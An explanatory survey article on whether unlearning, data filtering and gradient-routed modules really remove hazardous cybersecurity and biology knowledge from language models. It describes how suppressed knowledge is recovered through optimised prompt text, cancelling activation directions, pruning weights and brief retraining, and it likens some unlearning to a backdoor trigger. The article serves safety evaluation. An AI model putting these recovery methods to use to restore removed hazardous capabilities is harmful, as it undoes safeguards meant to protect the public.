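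*Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that researchers examined 23 publicly available models that other researchers had put through unlearning on cybersecurity. Some of the models scored close to 25% on the ordinary multiple-choice test, in which a model answers by choosing a letter. When the models ranked the written-out answers instead, 14 of the 23 still put the right one first for most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

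Leaving out the questions that the model already got wrong makes this a sensitive test, because unlearning can only remove knowledge the model had. But it also makes the sample favor questions whose right answer stands out by its wording, and a model that knew no cybersecurity might get well over 25% of those right. Clever guessing could hardly explain it if one of the 14 ranked the right answer first on 90% of the questions, but it might explain a good part of a 51% score.

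The other nine models passed a harder test than the letter test, but they may still hold the knowledge. If unlearning disrupts a model's calculations before it recalls the fact, the model will also rank the full answers in the wrong order.

Asking a model to choose a letter is sometimes a more sensitive test than asking it to choose among written-out answers. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) put an optimised string of text before the questions. This brought the score for choosing letters nearly back to its level before unlearning, but hardly improved the score for choosing among written-out answers. A tester who used only one format could have reported that the knowledge was back or that it was gone, depending on the format.

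### Reading and altering internal activity

A language model passes its input through several dozen layers. Each layer updates a list of numbers, and the model converts the final list into probabilities for the next token. A tester with white-box access can apply this conversion to the list from a middle layer to see which answer is most probable at that point, a technique called the logit lens. The tester can also alter the numbers while the model runs and see whether its answer changes.

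Łucki and colleagues tried both on the biology questions. They tested versions of Zephyr-7B trained with RMU and NPO and, for comparison, a version trained with DPO, an ordinary safety method, to refuse hazardous questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The original model scored 64.4%.

| Test | RMU | NPO | Refusal training (DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary letter test | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
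| Reading the middle layers (best layer) | 31.8 | 38.6 | 48.2 |
| Cancelling a shift in internal activity | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| Deleting a small set of weights | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |
| Optimised text before the question | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |

The RMU column shows how an audit can give false assurance. An auditor who read every layer of that model would have found almost nothing and might well have reported that the knowledge was gone. But the model recovered its full original score once Łucki and colleagues cancelled the shift that RMU had added to its internal activity, so the hazardous facts had been in the weights throughout. Reading the layers missed them because the model never got as far as recalling them.

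RMU pushes the activity for hazardous text towards a random pattern, so the rest of the network has to calculate with noise. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an earlier post on the method, reports that cancelling a single direction in the activity recovers a large part of the hazardous knowledge. Łucki and colleagues give a score of 54.2% for this simpler method.

Shone and Dunlap looked for the cause of the suppression in individual neurons. A neuron in these models is a small unit that responds to the text with varying strength and adds a fixed pattern of numbers, scaled by that strength, to the running list. Each model has about 460,000 neurons. According to 新智元, the study found two mechanisms.

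Some unlearning methods work like a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular kind of input sets off. Text about cybersecurity triggers a disturbance that disrupts the calculations that would have led to the answer. The methods that look most successful on the ordinary letter test work this way, so their low scores are real but come from the trigger.

With the other mechanism, the model seems to compute the answer in its middle layers and then lose it shortly before the output. Shone and Dunlap found this with gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR, a method designed to resist retraining. These methods increase the activity of neurons that are active on all kinds of text, usually by a factor of 3 to 50, and by several hundred for TAR.

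The earlier biology results fit this account. If NPO blocks an answer only near the output, a tester should be able to read some of it in the middle layers. Łucki and colleagues scored 38.6% there, against 29.5% at the output. With RMU, which disturbs the calculation, reading the layers gained only two points. Picking the best of several dozen layers inflates such scores a little, but it would hardly add nine points on 1,273 questions.

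In several of the 23 models, Shone and Dunlap returned a few dozen neurons to their state before unlearning, and some of the suppressed answers ranked first again. The restored neurons might have brought the facts back from the original model, but evidence about how models store facts makes this less likely. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that making a model get one fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. 新智元 gives a range of 44 to 273 neurons for 15 of the 18 facts tested. A few dozen neurons therefore have little room for the answers to many separate questions, though they could easily hold a switch that blocks those answers.

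When Shone and Dunlap ranked the answers, models unlearned with K-FADE and CUT did better than most. They put the right answer first only 32% to 47% of the time, while 14 of the models did so more than half the time. But when the researchers cancelled a single direction in the models' internal activity, the figure rose to between 72% and 84%. Most of the apparent forgetting in these models was also suppression, so a place among the nine better models is weak evidence of removal.

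Altering a model can reveal knowledge that reading it misses, but failing to find knowledge this way is weak evidence that it is gone. NPO never scored above 46.0% in the table. It may have removed a third or more of the knowledge, or the tests may have missed some of what remained. Retraining gave clearer evidence of how much knowledge remained.

### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

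Retraining a model on the forgotten facts may teach it those facts again, so recovery by fine-tuning doesn't prove that the knowledge was still there. Earlier testers therefore trained very briefly and treated fast recovery as a sign that the knowledge had remained, but nobody could say how fast recovery had to be to count as evidence. Deeb and Roger (2024) improved on this in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* by retraining on some of the forgotten facts and testing on the others.

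They begin with a strict definition of removal. Suppose a model has learned that the World Health Organization dates from 1948. Unlearning has removed this fact if the weights would now be no different, apart from random variation, had the true year been 1949. In symbols, Y is the answer, θ the weights before unlearning and U(θ) the weights after it, and removal requires

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The definition applies only to facts that nobody could guess. General knowledge rules out a founding date a million years ago, but it does not settle 1948 against 1949.

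Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an experiment:

1. They collect facts that the model knows and that do not help anyone work out one another.
2. They apply the unlearning method to all of the facts, written as ordinary sentences.
3. They split the facts at random into five groups of 157.
4. They retrain the model on four of the groups, this time as multiple-choice questions.
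5. They test it on the fifth group, which the retraining never touched.
6. They put the original model through the same retraining and divide the first score by the second to get the recovery rate.

If unlearning has taught the model a general habit of not producing these facts, retraining on 628 of them may break the habit for the remaining 157 as well. If the 157 are gone, retraining on the other 628 should not help the model recover them. This test depends on the facts being independent. The dates of two battles in the same campaign would be unsuitable, because a model that relearned one could estimate the other, and evaluators would wrongly conclude that it had hidden knowledge. Deeb and Roger did not use WMDP as it stood because some of its questions rely on the same piece of information and others test skills, so they made a version with less overlap. Forgotten facts that follow from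 what a model still knows are a separate problem.

The experiments also used the years of major 20th-century events and questions from MMLU. Most were run on Llama 3 8B, an open model. The unlearning methods were RMU, GradDiff and training on wrong answers. The results include only unlearned models that had lost no more than 5% of their accuracy on the retained material. For facts from pretraining, every method had a recovery rate of at least 88%.

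The 88% is a ratio of two test scores, and both include correct guesses. A model that had lost all the knowledge would still score about 25% by guessing, which is a recovery rate of 36% if the original model scores 70%. Subtracting the 25% from both scores lowers the recovery rate from 88% to about 80%, so most of the knowledge still came back.

Deeb and Roger also ran a positive control. They trained only the first half of a model's layers on random birthdays until the model scored 98%. Then they applied unlearning only to the second half, so the birthdays had to remain in the first. The score on the birthdays to be forgotten fell to 35%, while the score on other birthdays stayed at 82%, so unlearning had suppressed particular people's birthdays and not birthdays in general. Retraining on some of the suppressed birthdays brought the score on the rest back to 83%.

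That is 85% of the original 98%, in a model from which nothing had been removed. The recovery rates for pretraining facts were at least as high. The two experiments used different facts, so the comparison is rough, but the results for RMU and the other methods are about what one would expect if they had removed nothing.

To check independence, Deeb and Roger took a model that had never seen any of the random birthdays, trained it on some of them, and tested it on others. Its best score was 31.2%, a little above the 25% expected from guessing, but picking the best result from many training runs and stages would alone raise the score by a few points. This control works for random birthdays but is much harder to run on historical dates or biology, because every capable model has read about them. For these pretraining facts, independence depends mainly on how carefully the researchers chose the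 questions.

The birthdays also gave the only result in favour of unlearning. In the main experiment, where a model learned them through ordinary fine-tuning, RMU again had a high recovery rate, but the other two methods stayed below 35%. If the original model scored close to 100%, models unlearned with those two methods scored within a few points of the model that had never seen the birthdays. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which are easier to reverse, though they tested only one set of facts learned this way. If they are right, tests based on invented people, such as TOFU, make unlearning look more robust than it would be on knowledge from pretraining.

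A low recovery rate would still not prove removal. Deeb and Roger point out that a method could hide each fact in a different part of the model, so that retraining on some facts would not bring back the rest. Other methods are designed to make retraining difficult. Deeb and Roger tested one of these, RepNoise, and eventually got as much out of the model as they got from the original. This took a more extensive search for suitable training settings, and RepNoise would have looked successful if they had stopped earlier.

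The design also works only for separate facts. Evaluators can't divide a skill such as writing code into independent halves, retrain the model on one, and test it on the other. Some of the abilities that worry people most, such as finding flaws in software, are skills of this kind.

### Ten examples with nothing hazardous in them

To avoid teaching the answers, Łucki and colleagues also retrained the models on material from outside the forget set. After training on ten examples from WMDP's retain set, which covers harmless neighbouring subjects such as general biology, the RMU model scored 61.6% on the hazardous questions, the refusal-trained model 57.0% and the NPO model 52.7%. With 1,000 such examples, all three recovered completely. So NPO's better results in the table above came from tests that failed to detect knowledge the model still had.

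For RMU, the rise from 29.9% to 61.6% is about 400 more right answers. Ten passages of general biology cannot contain the answers to 400 questions about dangerous biology. The passages could have repaired the model's ability to choose a letter, but the weights still had to contain the information needed to choose the right one.

Training on five examples from the forget set brought the RMU model to 62.4%. This score is slightly higher but is weaker evidence, because the examples deal with the hazardous subject itself. Feng and colleagues attribute the 62.4% to training on five retain-set examples, which makes the result look more striking than it was.

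Łucki and colleagues conclude that unlearning is not fundamentally different from refusal training, since both mainly obscure what a model knows. Their results support this for attackers who have the weights, but suppression can still be useful against those who don't. RMU's designers had in mind an attacker who can only send text to the model, and so cannot retrain it or cancel anything in its layers. The optimised text in the table could in principle work through an ordinary chat window, but Łucki and colleagues needed the weights to find it.

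A recovered score can also overstate what a user would get from the model. Some of the optimised texts that raised the RMU model's score still left it writing gibberish. Others made it talk normally again, but its answers to the hazardous questions were often wrong and overconfident. Choosing the right option out of four is evidence that some knowledge is in the weights, but much weaker evidence that someone could use the model to do harm, so the two claims need different tests.

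### Whether retraining reveals knowledge or teaches it

Feng and colleagues accept that unlearning may often be shallow, but they think the usual tests cannot establish this. They took Phi-1.5, a small model released before the TOFU authors were invented, and trained it on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about some of them. It then did significantly better on questions about the other authors. The model had no earlier knowledge of these authors to recover, so the training must have taught it something, perhaps how the questions were built or which kinds of answer tended to be right.

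This set has ten questions per author, so the result depends on keeping all ten on the same side of the split. If the researchers did that, they have shown that using unrelated people on each side is not enough to make a test independent. If the tested model had been through unlearning, an evaluator would have counted the same improvement as recovered knowledge.

They also argue that optimised text could, in principle, supply the answers itself, even if the model's weights held none of the knowledge. The string that Łucki and colleagues found is 100 tokens long, and each token comes from a vocabulary of about 32,000, so the string can carry roughly 1,500 bits of information. Storing the correct letters for 55% of about 1,300 four-option questions takes some 1,430 bits.

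Although the string has room for the answers, it may not contain them. Łucki and colleagues searched for it using only six questions, so most of the other answers had no obvious way to get into it. The only plausible route is through the original model, which the search also used and which could answer many of the other questions.

Feng and colleagues tried to show that such a leak can happen. They overtrained a copy of a small Llama model on all the biology questions, then used this copy and seven of the questions to find a string. Putting the string before the questions raised the original model's score from 39.9% to 53.8%. They take this as evidence that the string carried answers from the copy. But the string might equally have drawn out knowledge the original model already had, since better wording often improves a small model's exam results. Testing the string on a model known to lack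 the answers would have distinguished the two explanations.

The objection that a recovery method may itself supply the answers is strongest against optimised text and against retraining on questions that resemble the test. It is much weaker against deleting weights, which adds no facts to a model unless the choice of weights encodes the answers. When Łucki and colleagues deleted 0.9% of the RMU model's weights, its score rose from 29.9% to 54.0%. The recovery after retraining on ten harmless examples is nearly as hard to attribute to the method. Together with Deeb and Roger's results, these findings make a strong case that RMU suppresses most of the hazardous knowledge it was meant to remove, although the exact share is less certain than the published percentages suggest.

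Feng and colleagues recommend that testers add as little new information to the model as they can and test the kinds of output that matter in use, including free text. They also found that retraining needed fewer examples when its format matched the one used for unlearning. A tester who does not know how the developer carried out the unlearning may therefore retrain in the wrong format and underestimate how much knowledge remains. Retraining that teaches the model new information can lead to an overestimate.

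### Forecasting recovery without retraining

Retraining every model with many different settings takes a lot of computation. In *Measure, Don't Optimize*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) read a model's internal activity once, before any retraining, to try to predict how easily knowledge would return. They call their measure J-Access.

It uses the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a refinement of the logit lens. The logit lens treats the numbers in a middle layer as if they were already in the form that the last layer uses, and unlearning can invalidate that assumption. The J-lens first uses a large sample of ordinary text to estimate how a change in the middle layer usually affects a later one. It then uses this average effect to translate the middle layer's numbers before converting them into words.

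Song and colleagues give a model questions that point to a forgotten TOFU author without naming the author. They keep the questions for which the model does not produce the name, and count how often part of the name is among the ten words that the lens ranks highest in the middle-to-late layers. If A is this share, then

J-Access = (A of the unlearned model − A of the reference model) ÷ (A of the original model − A of the reference model)

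A score of 1 means that the name is as easy to recover as it was before unlearning (the positive control). A score of 0 means that it is no easier to recover than from a model that was never trained on data about the author (the reference model).

They applied it to 398 published models covering eight unlearning methods and many settings. The median score was 0.69, and 73% of the models scored clearly above the reference model. Models trained to reply "I don't know" by the simpler of two methods had a median of 1.00, as expected if training had changed little besides the reply. The median was 0.88 for RMU and 0.00 for NPO.

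The source of the knowledge may explain why NPO's result seems at odds with Shone and Dunlap's finding that NPO only blocks answers near the output. They studied cybersecurity knowledge from pretraining, while TOFU uses facts about fictional authors that the model learned in fine-tuning. Two of the three methods Deeb and Roger tested did seem to remove knowledge learned in fine-tuning.

Song and colleagues then retrained a selection of the models on some of the forgotten authors and tested them on others. They did the same to the reference model and subtracted its gains. This addresses most of Feng and colleagues' concern, because anything the retraining teaches should benefit the reference model too. Models with higher J-Access needed fewer training steps to recover (a rank correlation of −0.70, where −1 would be a perfect inverse match). J-Access was more weakly correlated with how much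 they recovered, at 0.35, though this rose to 0.71 when the measure also included words from the answers. Among models that had already passed a lenient Forget Quality threshold, the correlation was only 0.18, so J-Access would be little help to a developer choosing between models that have passed the ordinary tests.

J-Access also fails to predict which facts will return. Given one fact that came back and one that did not, it identified the one that came back 50.4% of the time, about the same as chance. Song and colleagues suggest that unlearning closes a route that all the facts share, and that retraining on any of them reopens it. The traces of a single fact would then be of little use in predicting whether it returns. A person could not rely on such a score to find out whether a model has lost their telephone number.

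The retraining also showed that some models had lost most of the targeted knowledge. Song and colleagues compared versions of the same method using a separate measure of deletion, which transplants internal activity from one model into another to see whether it still carries the knowledge. Among the GradDiff models, retraining recovered only 2.5% of the tested facts in those with deep deletion by this measure, but 80% in those with shallow deletion. For RMU the figures were zero and 69.5%. The deep GradDiff models also kept more of their general ability than the shallow ones. So knowing which method was used is not enough to tell whether it removed the knowledge, at least for facts that a model learned through fine-tuning. These results don't show that any setting does as well on WMDP, and Deeb and Roger's attempts with stronger unlearning are discouraging. They strengthened RMU until accuracy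 on the retained material had dropped to 25%, and retraining still brought back much of what the model was supposed to have forgotten.

Training a model directly for a low J-Access score can hide names from the lens without removing the underlying knowledge. When Song and colleagues added a penalty for a high score to the unlearning process, the score fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but the measure of deletion hardly changed, and the share of facts that came back after retraining rose from 28% to 39%.

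## Testing models whose hazardous knowledge was filtered out or kept in removable modules

Because unlearning often only suppresses knowledge, some developers try to keep a model from acquiring hazardous knowledge at all. They filter the training data, removing documents on a hazardous subject before training begins. They can then claim that the model never learned the subject, which is a stronger claim than that it unlearned it. Retraining can't uncover knowledge that the weights never held, so an attacker has to teach the model the subject, which takes much more text and computing time than recovering suppressed knowledge.

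The evidence for the claim is also of a better kind, because a tester with access to the training data can search ordinary text as well as the weights.

The filter may have missed or mislabelled some documents. The model may have picked up part of the subject from neighbouring fields. A user can also paste the missing facts into the prompt. A tester has to check for all of these before accepting that a filtered model lacks the knowledge.

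### Training without dangerous biology

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and on 550 billion tokens of text. One model got unfiltered text and the others got filtered text. To build the filter, the researchers had a language model list key terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. Software then searched every training document for those terms. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two and went straight into the training set. The stronger version of the filter removed all the rest. A weaker version ran some of the rest through a classifier, a small model trained to tell hazardous biology from harmless text, and kept those classified as harmless. Filtering with the classifier added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

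*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that this classifier catches 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. For every 100 hazardous documents, it would discard 98 along with about 125 harmless ones, and let 2 through. Those misses matter more for facts that appear in many documents. If the misses are independent, the classifier has an 82% chance of catching every copy of a fact that appears in 10 documents, but only a 13% chance if the fact appears in 100. One or two surviving copies may not be enough for a model to learn a fact. But Shilov and colleagues warn that larger models learn from fewer examples, so a miss rate that is harmless in a small model may be too high for a large one.

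Outsiders can rarely do even this rough calculation for a commercial model. O'Brien and colleagues note that several leading developers had said publicly that they filter their training data, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked the result.

WMDP's biology questions turned out to be a poor test of the filtered models. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option scores 46%, while their unfiltered model scored only about 50%, so a model that knew no biology could have nearly matched it. They therefore made two harder versions. For the first, they dropped every question that three other language models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. For the second, they kept 1,076 questions and had the model rate each written-out answer separately, so that it could not compare the options.

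On the written-out answers, the filtered models scored about as well as random guessing. On the letter questions, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models treated with circuit breaking, a method applied after training that scrambles a model's internal activity on hazardous text. A tester with only the letter scores would have ranked circuit breaking above filtering, even though circuit breaking suppresses knowledge that the filtered models actually lacked.

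Without retraining the NPO model, Łucki and colleagues never got it above 46.0% on these questions. A test-taker with no knowledge can reach that score by choosing the longest option, so those scores alone don't prove that the model still knew any biology. The RMU model recovered fully, to a score too high for that strategy to explain.

### Retraining a model that has nothing to recover

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by retraining them for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of scientific text the filter had removed. This took around 17 hours on two high-end chips. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as the models with safeguards added after training. This resistance has limits, because a model trained on enough virology papers will eventually learn some virology.

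Retraining on unrelated text gives a cleaner comparison. When O'Brien and colleagues retrained the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, the circuit-breaking models quickly regained their hazardous knowledge, while the filtered models' scores did not change. The filtered models serve as a control because they show how such retraining affects a model with no hazardous knowledge to recover. Łucki and colleagues lacked this control when they restored an unlearned model's hazardous knowledge by retraining it on ten harmless passages.

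Two other results give reason to doubt some apparent recoveries. In one, O'Brien and colleagues altered the filtered models' internal activity, using 32 spare questions to find the change that helped most. Scores on the letter questions rose a surprising amount, but scores on the written-out answers did not. They suspect the change improved the models' general technique for multiple-choice exams.

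The other result came from an attempt to strengthen the filter with misinformation. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the hazardous documents to make them wrong, then trained models on the false versions. They found no convincing benefit, and fine-tuning the filtered models on the false documents often raised their scores on the hazardous questions. The rewriting may have left some correct facts in the documents. The researchers think the documents made the models familiar enough with biology vocabulary to guess better.

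All these tests share some of their material with the filter. The filter's key terms came from WMDP's collection of hazardous documents, the retraining text was that same collection, and the exam questions came from the same project. This overlap made the filter especially likely to remove what the exam covers. The results are weaker evidence of how well it removes hazardous biology found in forum posts or in languages other than English, where its key terms would match less of the text.

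### Facts supplied in the prompt

A model that never learned a fact can still use it when someone provides it. To measure this, O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers and had a language model write a hard question about each that a non-expert could easily answer with the abstract. They tested the models on these questions both with and without the abstracts.

When given the abstracts, the filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered model. Filtering had removed the facts, but the models could still understand text that contained them. The circuit-breaking models did badly even when given the answer, because the method disrupts how a model processes the subject, whatever the source of the text. Combining filtering with circuit breaking therefore protected against more kinds of attack than either did alone, but no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained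 the model and supplied the abstracts.

This limits what a developer can claim about a filtered model. Even if the weights do not contain a piece of information, the product may still help with the subject, especially if it can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right document could also read it without the model's help, so the extra danger may be small. That seems fair for a single fact, but it is less reassuring if the user needs help combining and understanding twenty papers.

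### Confining a subject to its own weights

Filtering produces one model that lacks the filtered knowledge for every user, so a company that wants to offer virology knowledge to a vaccine laboratory and withhold it from everyone else would have to train two models. Gradient routing can produce both versions in a single training run.

In ordinary training, the model makes small corrections to weights throughout the network after each prediction. These corrections are together called the gradient. With gradient routing, text on a chosen subject can change only the weights reserved for that subject. After training, the developer sets those weights to zero, which should remove most of what the model learned about the subject.

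Shilov and colleagues developed a version that they call SGTM, for selective gradient masking. It sorts the training text by how sure a classifier is of the topic:

- Text that is clearly about the subject changes only the reserved weights.
- For text that is clearly about something else, the software switches the reserved weights off, so that the rest of the model learns to work without them.
- Text that the classifier is unsure about changes all the weights, as in ordinary training.

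The method's main advantage over filtering is that it copes better with missing or wrong labels. If a filter fails to recognise a biology article, the whole model learns from it. With gradient routing, the reserved weights already handle most of the processing of biology text, so an unrecognised biology article mostly changes those weights, an effect researchers call absorption.

Shilov and colleagues tested absorption on small models trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They knew each story's language, so they could hide the labels of a chosen share of the Spanish ones. With filtering, a few unlabeled Spanish stories made the model considerably better at Spanish. With SGTM, the improvement was slower, but the model was also somewhat worse at English than the filtered one. Less Spanish leaked into the general weights as the models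 grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, but even the largest is tiny.

After its reserved weights are removed, a model may give every Spanish word an extremely low probability because it no longer predicts that text will be in Spanish. It would then predict Spanish very poorly even if it retained much of what it had learned about how the language works, making the removal look more effective than it was. Before measuring, the researchers therefore trained a simple correction that shifts each token's probability by a fixed amount. Any remaining errors were more likely to reflect a real loss of knowledge.

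In their larger experiment, they removed biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. They then retrained it on biology and measured how much text it needed before it predicted biology articles as well as a normally trained model. They did the same with an RMU model and two filtered models.

| Method | Biology text needed to catch up |
|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU | 13 million tokens |
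| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 92 million tokens |
| SGTM | 92 million tokens |

The strictly filtered model, which is the reference here, needed 92 million tokens. The RMU model needed a seventh of that, so it must have kept much of its biology knowledge, while the SGTM model had kept none that this test could detect. The model that lost only its biology articles needed slightly fewer tokens than the strictly filtered one, presumably because it had learned some biology from articles on medicine and chemistry. SGTM also made the model learn everything else about 6% more slowly.

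### One module for each subject

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. Their method is GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), and it adds a small module for each subject to every layer of the network. The output of this part of a layer is

h_out = m₁E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

Here h_in is the list of numbers that enters the layer, E₁ is the general part of the layer, and E₂ to E_N are the modules. Each m is a switch set to 1 (on) or 0 (off), and m₁ is always 1 because the general part is always on. To serve a user who may access virology knowledge but not cybersecurity knowledge, the company sets the virology switch to 1 and the cybersecurity switch to 0. Four modules give 16 possible combinations of switch settings.

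When the model trains on a virology paper, the general weights and the virology module predict the text together, and the software then updates the virology module. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a summary for general readers, describes the general weights as frozen during this update, but in the experiments they were frozen only some of the time. Roland and colleagues let a subject's text also change the general weights with a set probability, 0.5 in their main experiment, because this improves the model's command of the subject when the module is on. So even with perfect labels, it is not strictly true that a GRAM model with its virology module switched off "never learned" virology, and only tests can show how much the general weights picked up.

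If a company switches off a module on its own servers, the knowledge is still in the system, and a wrong setting would bring it back at full strength. In the terms used for absence claims, this is suppression. If the company instead deletes the module before publishing the weights, it has removed whatever the module held.

### Why true ignorance does not score zero

To measure what a model has lost, Roland and colleagues use the compute ratio. They start from loss, a number that says how badly a model predicts a text. They record how an ordinary model's loss on each subject falls during training, and fit a curve to it. Let s(ℓ) be the training step at which the curve reaches a loss of ℓ. Then

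compute ratio = s(loss of the tested model) ÷ s(final loss of the ordinary model)

If the ordinary model trained for 100,000 steps, and the tested model predicts virology papers only as well as the ordinary model did at step 61,000, the compute ratio for virology is 0.61.

The first experiment used two million synthetic children's stories on 48 topics, four of them removable. GRAM and filtering both scored 0.99 on Alien Encounters, a topic the models were meant to keep. GRAM scored 0.61 and filtering scored 0.65 on A Deadline or Time Limit, which the models were meant to lose.

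The filtered model scored slightly higher, at 0.65, though it had never read a story from that category, so the 0.61 doesn't show that most of the knowledge was still there. The filtered model had read many other children's stories, so it knew the vocabulary, the grammar and how such stories tend to go, and these account for most of the words in a story about a deadline. A ratio near zero would mean that the model predicted the story about as badly as a network at the start of training, which can't yet form a sentence. Roland and colleagues treat zero as the ideal for a removed subject. That may be a sensible goal for a safeguard, but the target for a test of absence is 0.65. A model that scored 0.1 would look more like one with a fault that the subject triggers than one that had never learned the subject.

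GRAM's slightly lower score probably does not mean that it removed more than filtering did. With its modules off, the GRAM model has narrower layers than the filtered model, and it was also slightly worse at the stories it was meant to keep (0.94 against 0.96).

The compute ratio also makes small differences in loss look large, because loss falls very slowly late in training. If loss is proportional to s^(−0.1), a curve of the general shape researchers often see, a compute ratio of 0.61 corresponds to a loss only about 5% higher than the ordinary model's. Even with so small an average difference, the model could be completely unable to predict the few words that matter, because most words in a specialised text are easy to predict. In a word-by-word analysis, Roland and colleagues did find that switching off a module mainly hurt predictions of a small number of specialised terms.

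### Results on real subjects

For a more realistic test, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web pages, scientific papers and code. They added about 40 million tokens for each of four removable subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. With the modules turned off, GRAM's results were close to those of filtering on all the measures, and it needed one training run instead of five.

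To check whether the knowledge was gone or only hidden, the researchers retrained each model on 512 sequences from the removed subject, about half a million tokens, and kept the version with the lowest loss. MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a model to be as uncertain as possible about the subject, had looked effective before retraining, which reversed most of its effect. The GRAM and filtered models resisted retraining much better. MaxEnt serves as a positive control because its result shows that half a million tokens is enough to expose at least one kind of suppression.

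Another method did about as well as GRAM. It trains a model on the general text alone, freezes it, and then trains a small add-on called a LoRA adapter for each subject. This arrangement is simpler for an absence claim because the general weights are never trained on the subject's labelled text. But unlike GRAM's modules, the adapters interfered with one another when several were on at once.

The methods differed most when labels were missing. Roland and colleagues hid half of the labels and treated unlabelled text as general text for filtering and for the adapters. The average compute ratio on the removed subjects was 0.85 for both of those methods and 0.60 for GRAM. This is an extreme case, because a filter that misses half of the hazardous text is much worse than the one O'Brien and colleagues built. Still, the filtered model's developer could truthfully say that it had filtered the training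 data, and that statement would be worth very little without a figure for how much the filter missed.

The researchers then repeated the comparison at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM stayed close to filtering throughout, though they did only one run at each of the two largest sizes, and GRAM's virology score with the module on was an outlier at 5 billion. Filtered models also scored lower on the removed subjects as they grew. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn general language, which a filtered model can get from other text, and that specialised knowledge makes up more of what larger models learn. A tester therefore needs a reference model the same size as the one being tested, because a smaller one would set the expected score for true ignorance too high.

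Resistance to retraining also improved with model size, but Roland and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly because the retraining sample stayed at half a million tokens while the training data grew in step with the models. If the other sizes had the same proportions as the 800-million model, the sample was about a fifth of the available text on a subject for the smallest model and about 0.2% for the largest. An attacker with the weights of a large model would not be limited to half a million tokens. O'Brien and colleagues used about 600 times as much, and in the Wikipedia experiment even the RMU model needed 13 million tokens to catch up fully.

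No one tested whether these models could do anything dangerous. Prediction loss usually tracks practical ability, but a model that predicts virology papers slightly worse than another can be just as useful for a particular laboratory task, or no use at all. The experiments also left out the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and that training might strengthen or weaken the separation between modules. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its production models and is not sure it ever will.

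Some hazardous knowledge may also be impossible to separate from useful knowledge. Virology shares much of its content with the rest of biology, so a developer who removes everything that would help with a dangerous virus will also remove a lot that a medical student needs. Cybersecurity is probably even harder to separate, because so much of it is ordinary programming.

### Removing hacking text from Kimi K3.1 Pro

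In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model of about 3 trillion parameters, and promised to publish its weights. The company had removed cyberattack material from the training data and, unusually, reported results for versions trained with and without that material. On its in-house test of how often a model can exploit real software flaws, the version trained with the material solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released model 81%, and its predecessor, Kimi K3, 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

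So the new training would have added about 57 percentage points to K3's score with the hacking material, and it still added about 48 after Moonshot removed that material. Roughly five-sixths of the improvement did not depend on the removed text. Removing it doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model still passed 81%, so the capability was far from absent.

The base model is part of the explanation. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of K3, and Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) places the cuts in the later stages of training. Whatever K3 had learned about security before the cuts was still in the weights. K3.1 Pro is therefore a poor example of a model that never learned a subject, and K3's 33.3% is not a reference score for such a model.

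The result also depends on the test, which puts much of the necessary information in the prompt, as with the biology abstracts. Maier reports that the model receives a program's source code and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. The model must still read unfamiliar code, spot a mistake, form a plan and try again when it fails. It can learn all of these skills from ordinary programming tasks, which Moonshot kept. A programmer who is very good at finding bugs already has most of the skills needed to exploit them, even without having read about hacking.

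Removing text takes away facts that appear only in that text, but it has much less effect on an ability that a model can also learn from other material. For hacking, that other material is most of what makes a coding model useful. Moonshot's figures don't show how much of the 81% came from general programming skill, K3's earlier training, or documents that the filter missed. Training a smaller model with no security text from the beginning would help separate these sources. Since the weights are now public, outsiders could also retrain the released model on a small amount of security text and measure how quickly it returns to 90.5%.

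Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow*, 2026). This is a claim about the model's rank, not a claim that the ability was gone, and testers can check it by running other models on the same tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did so on three simulated computer networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the released model performed about as well as an Anthropic model that had been at the frontier in June, four months before K3.1 Pro came out.

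## Forgotten facts that can be inferred from what remains

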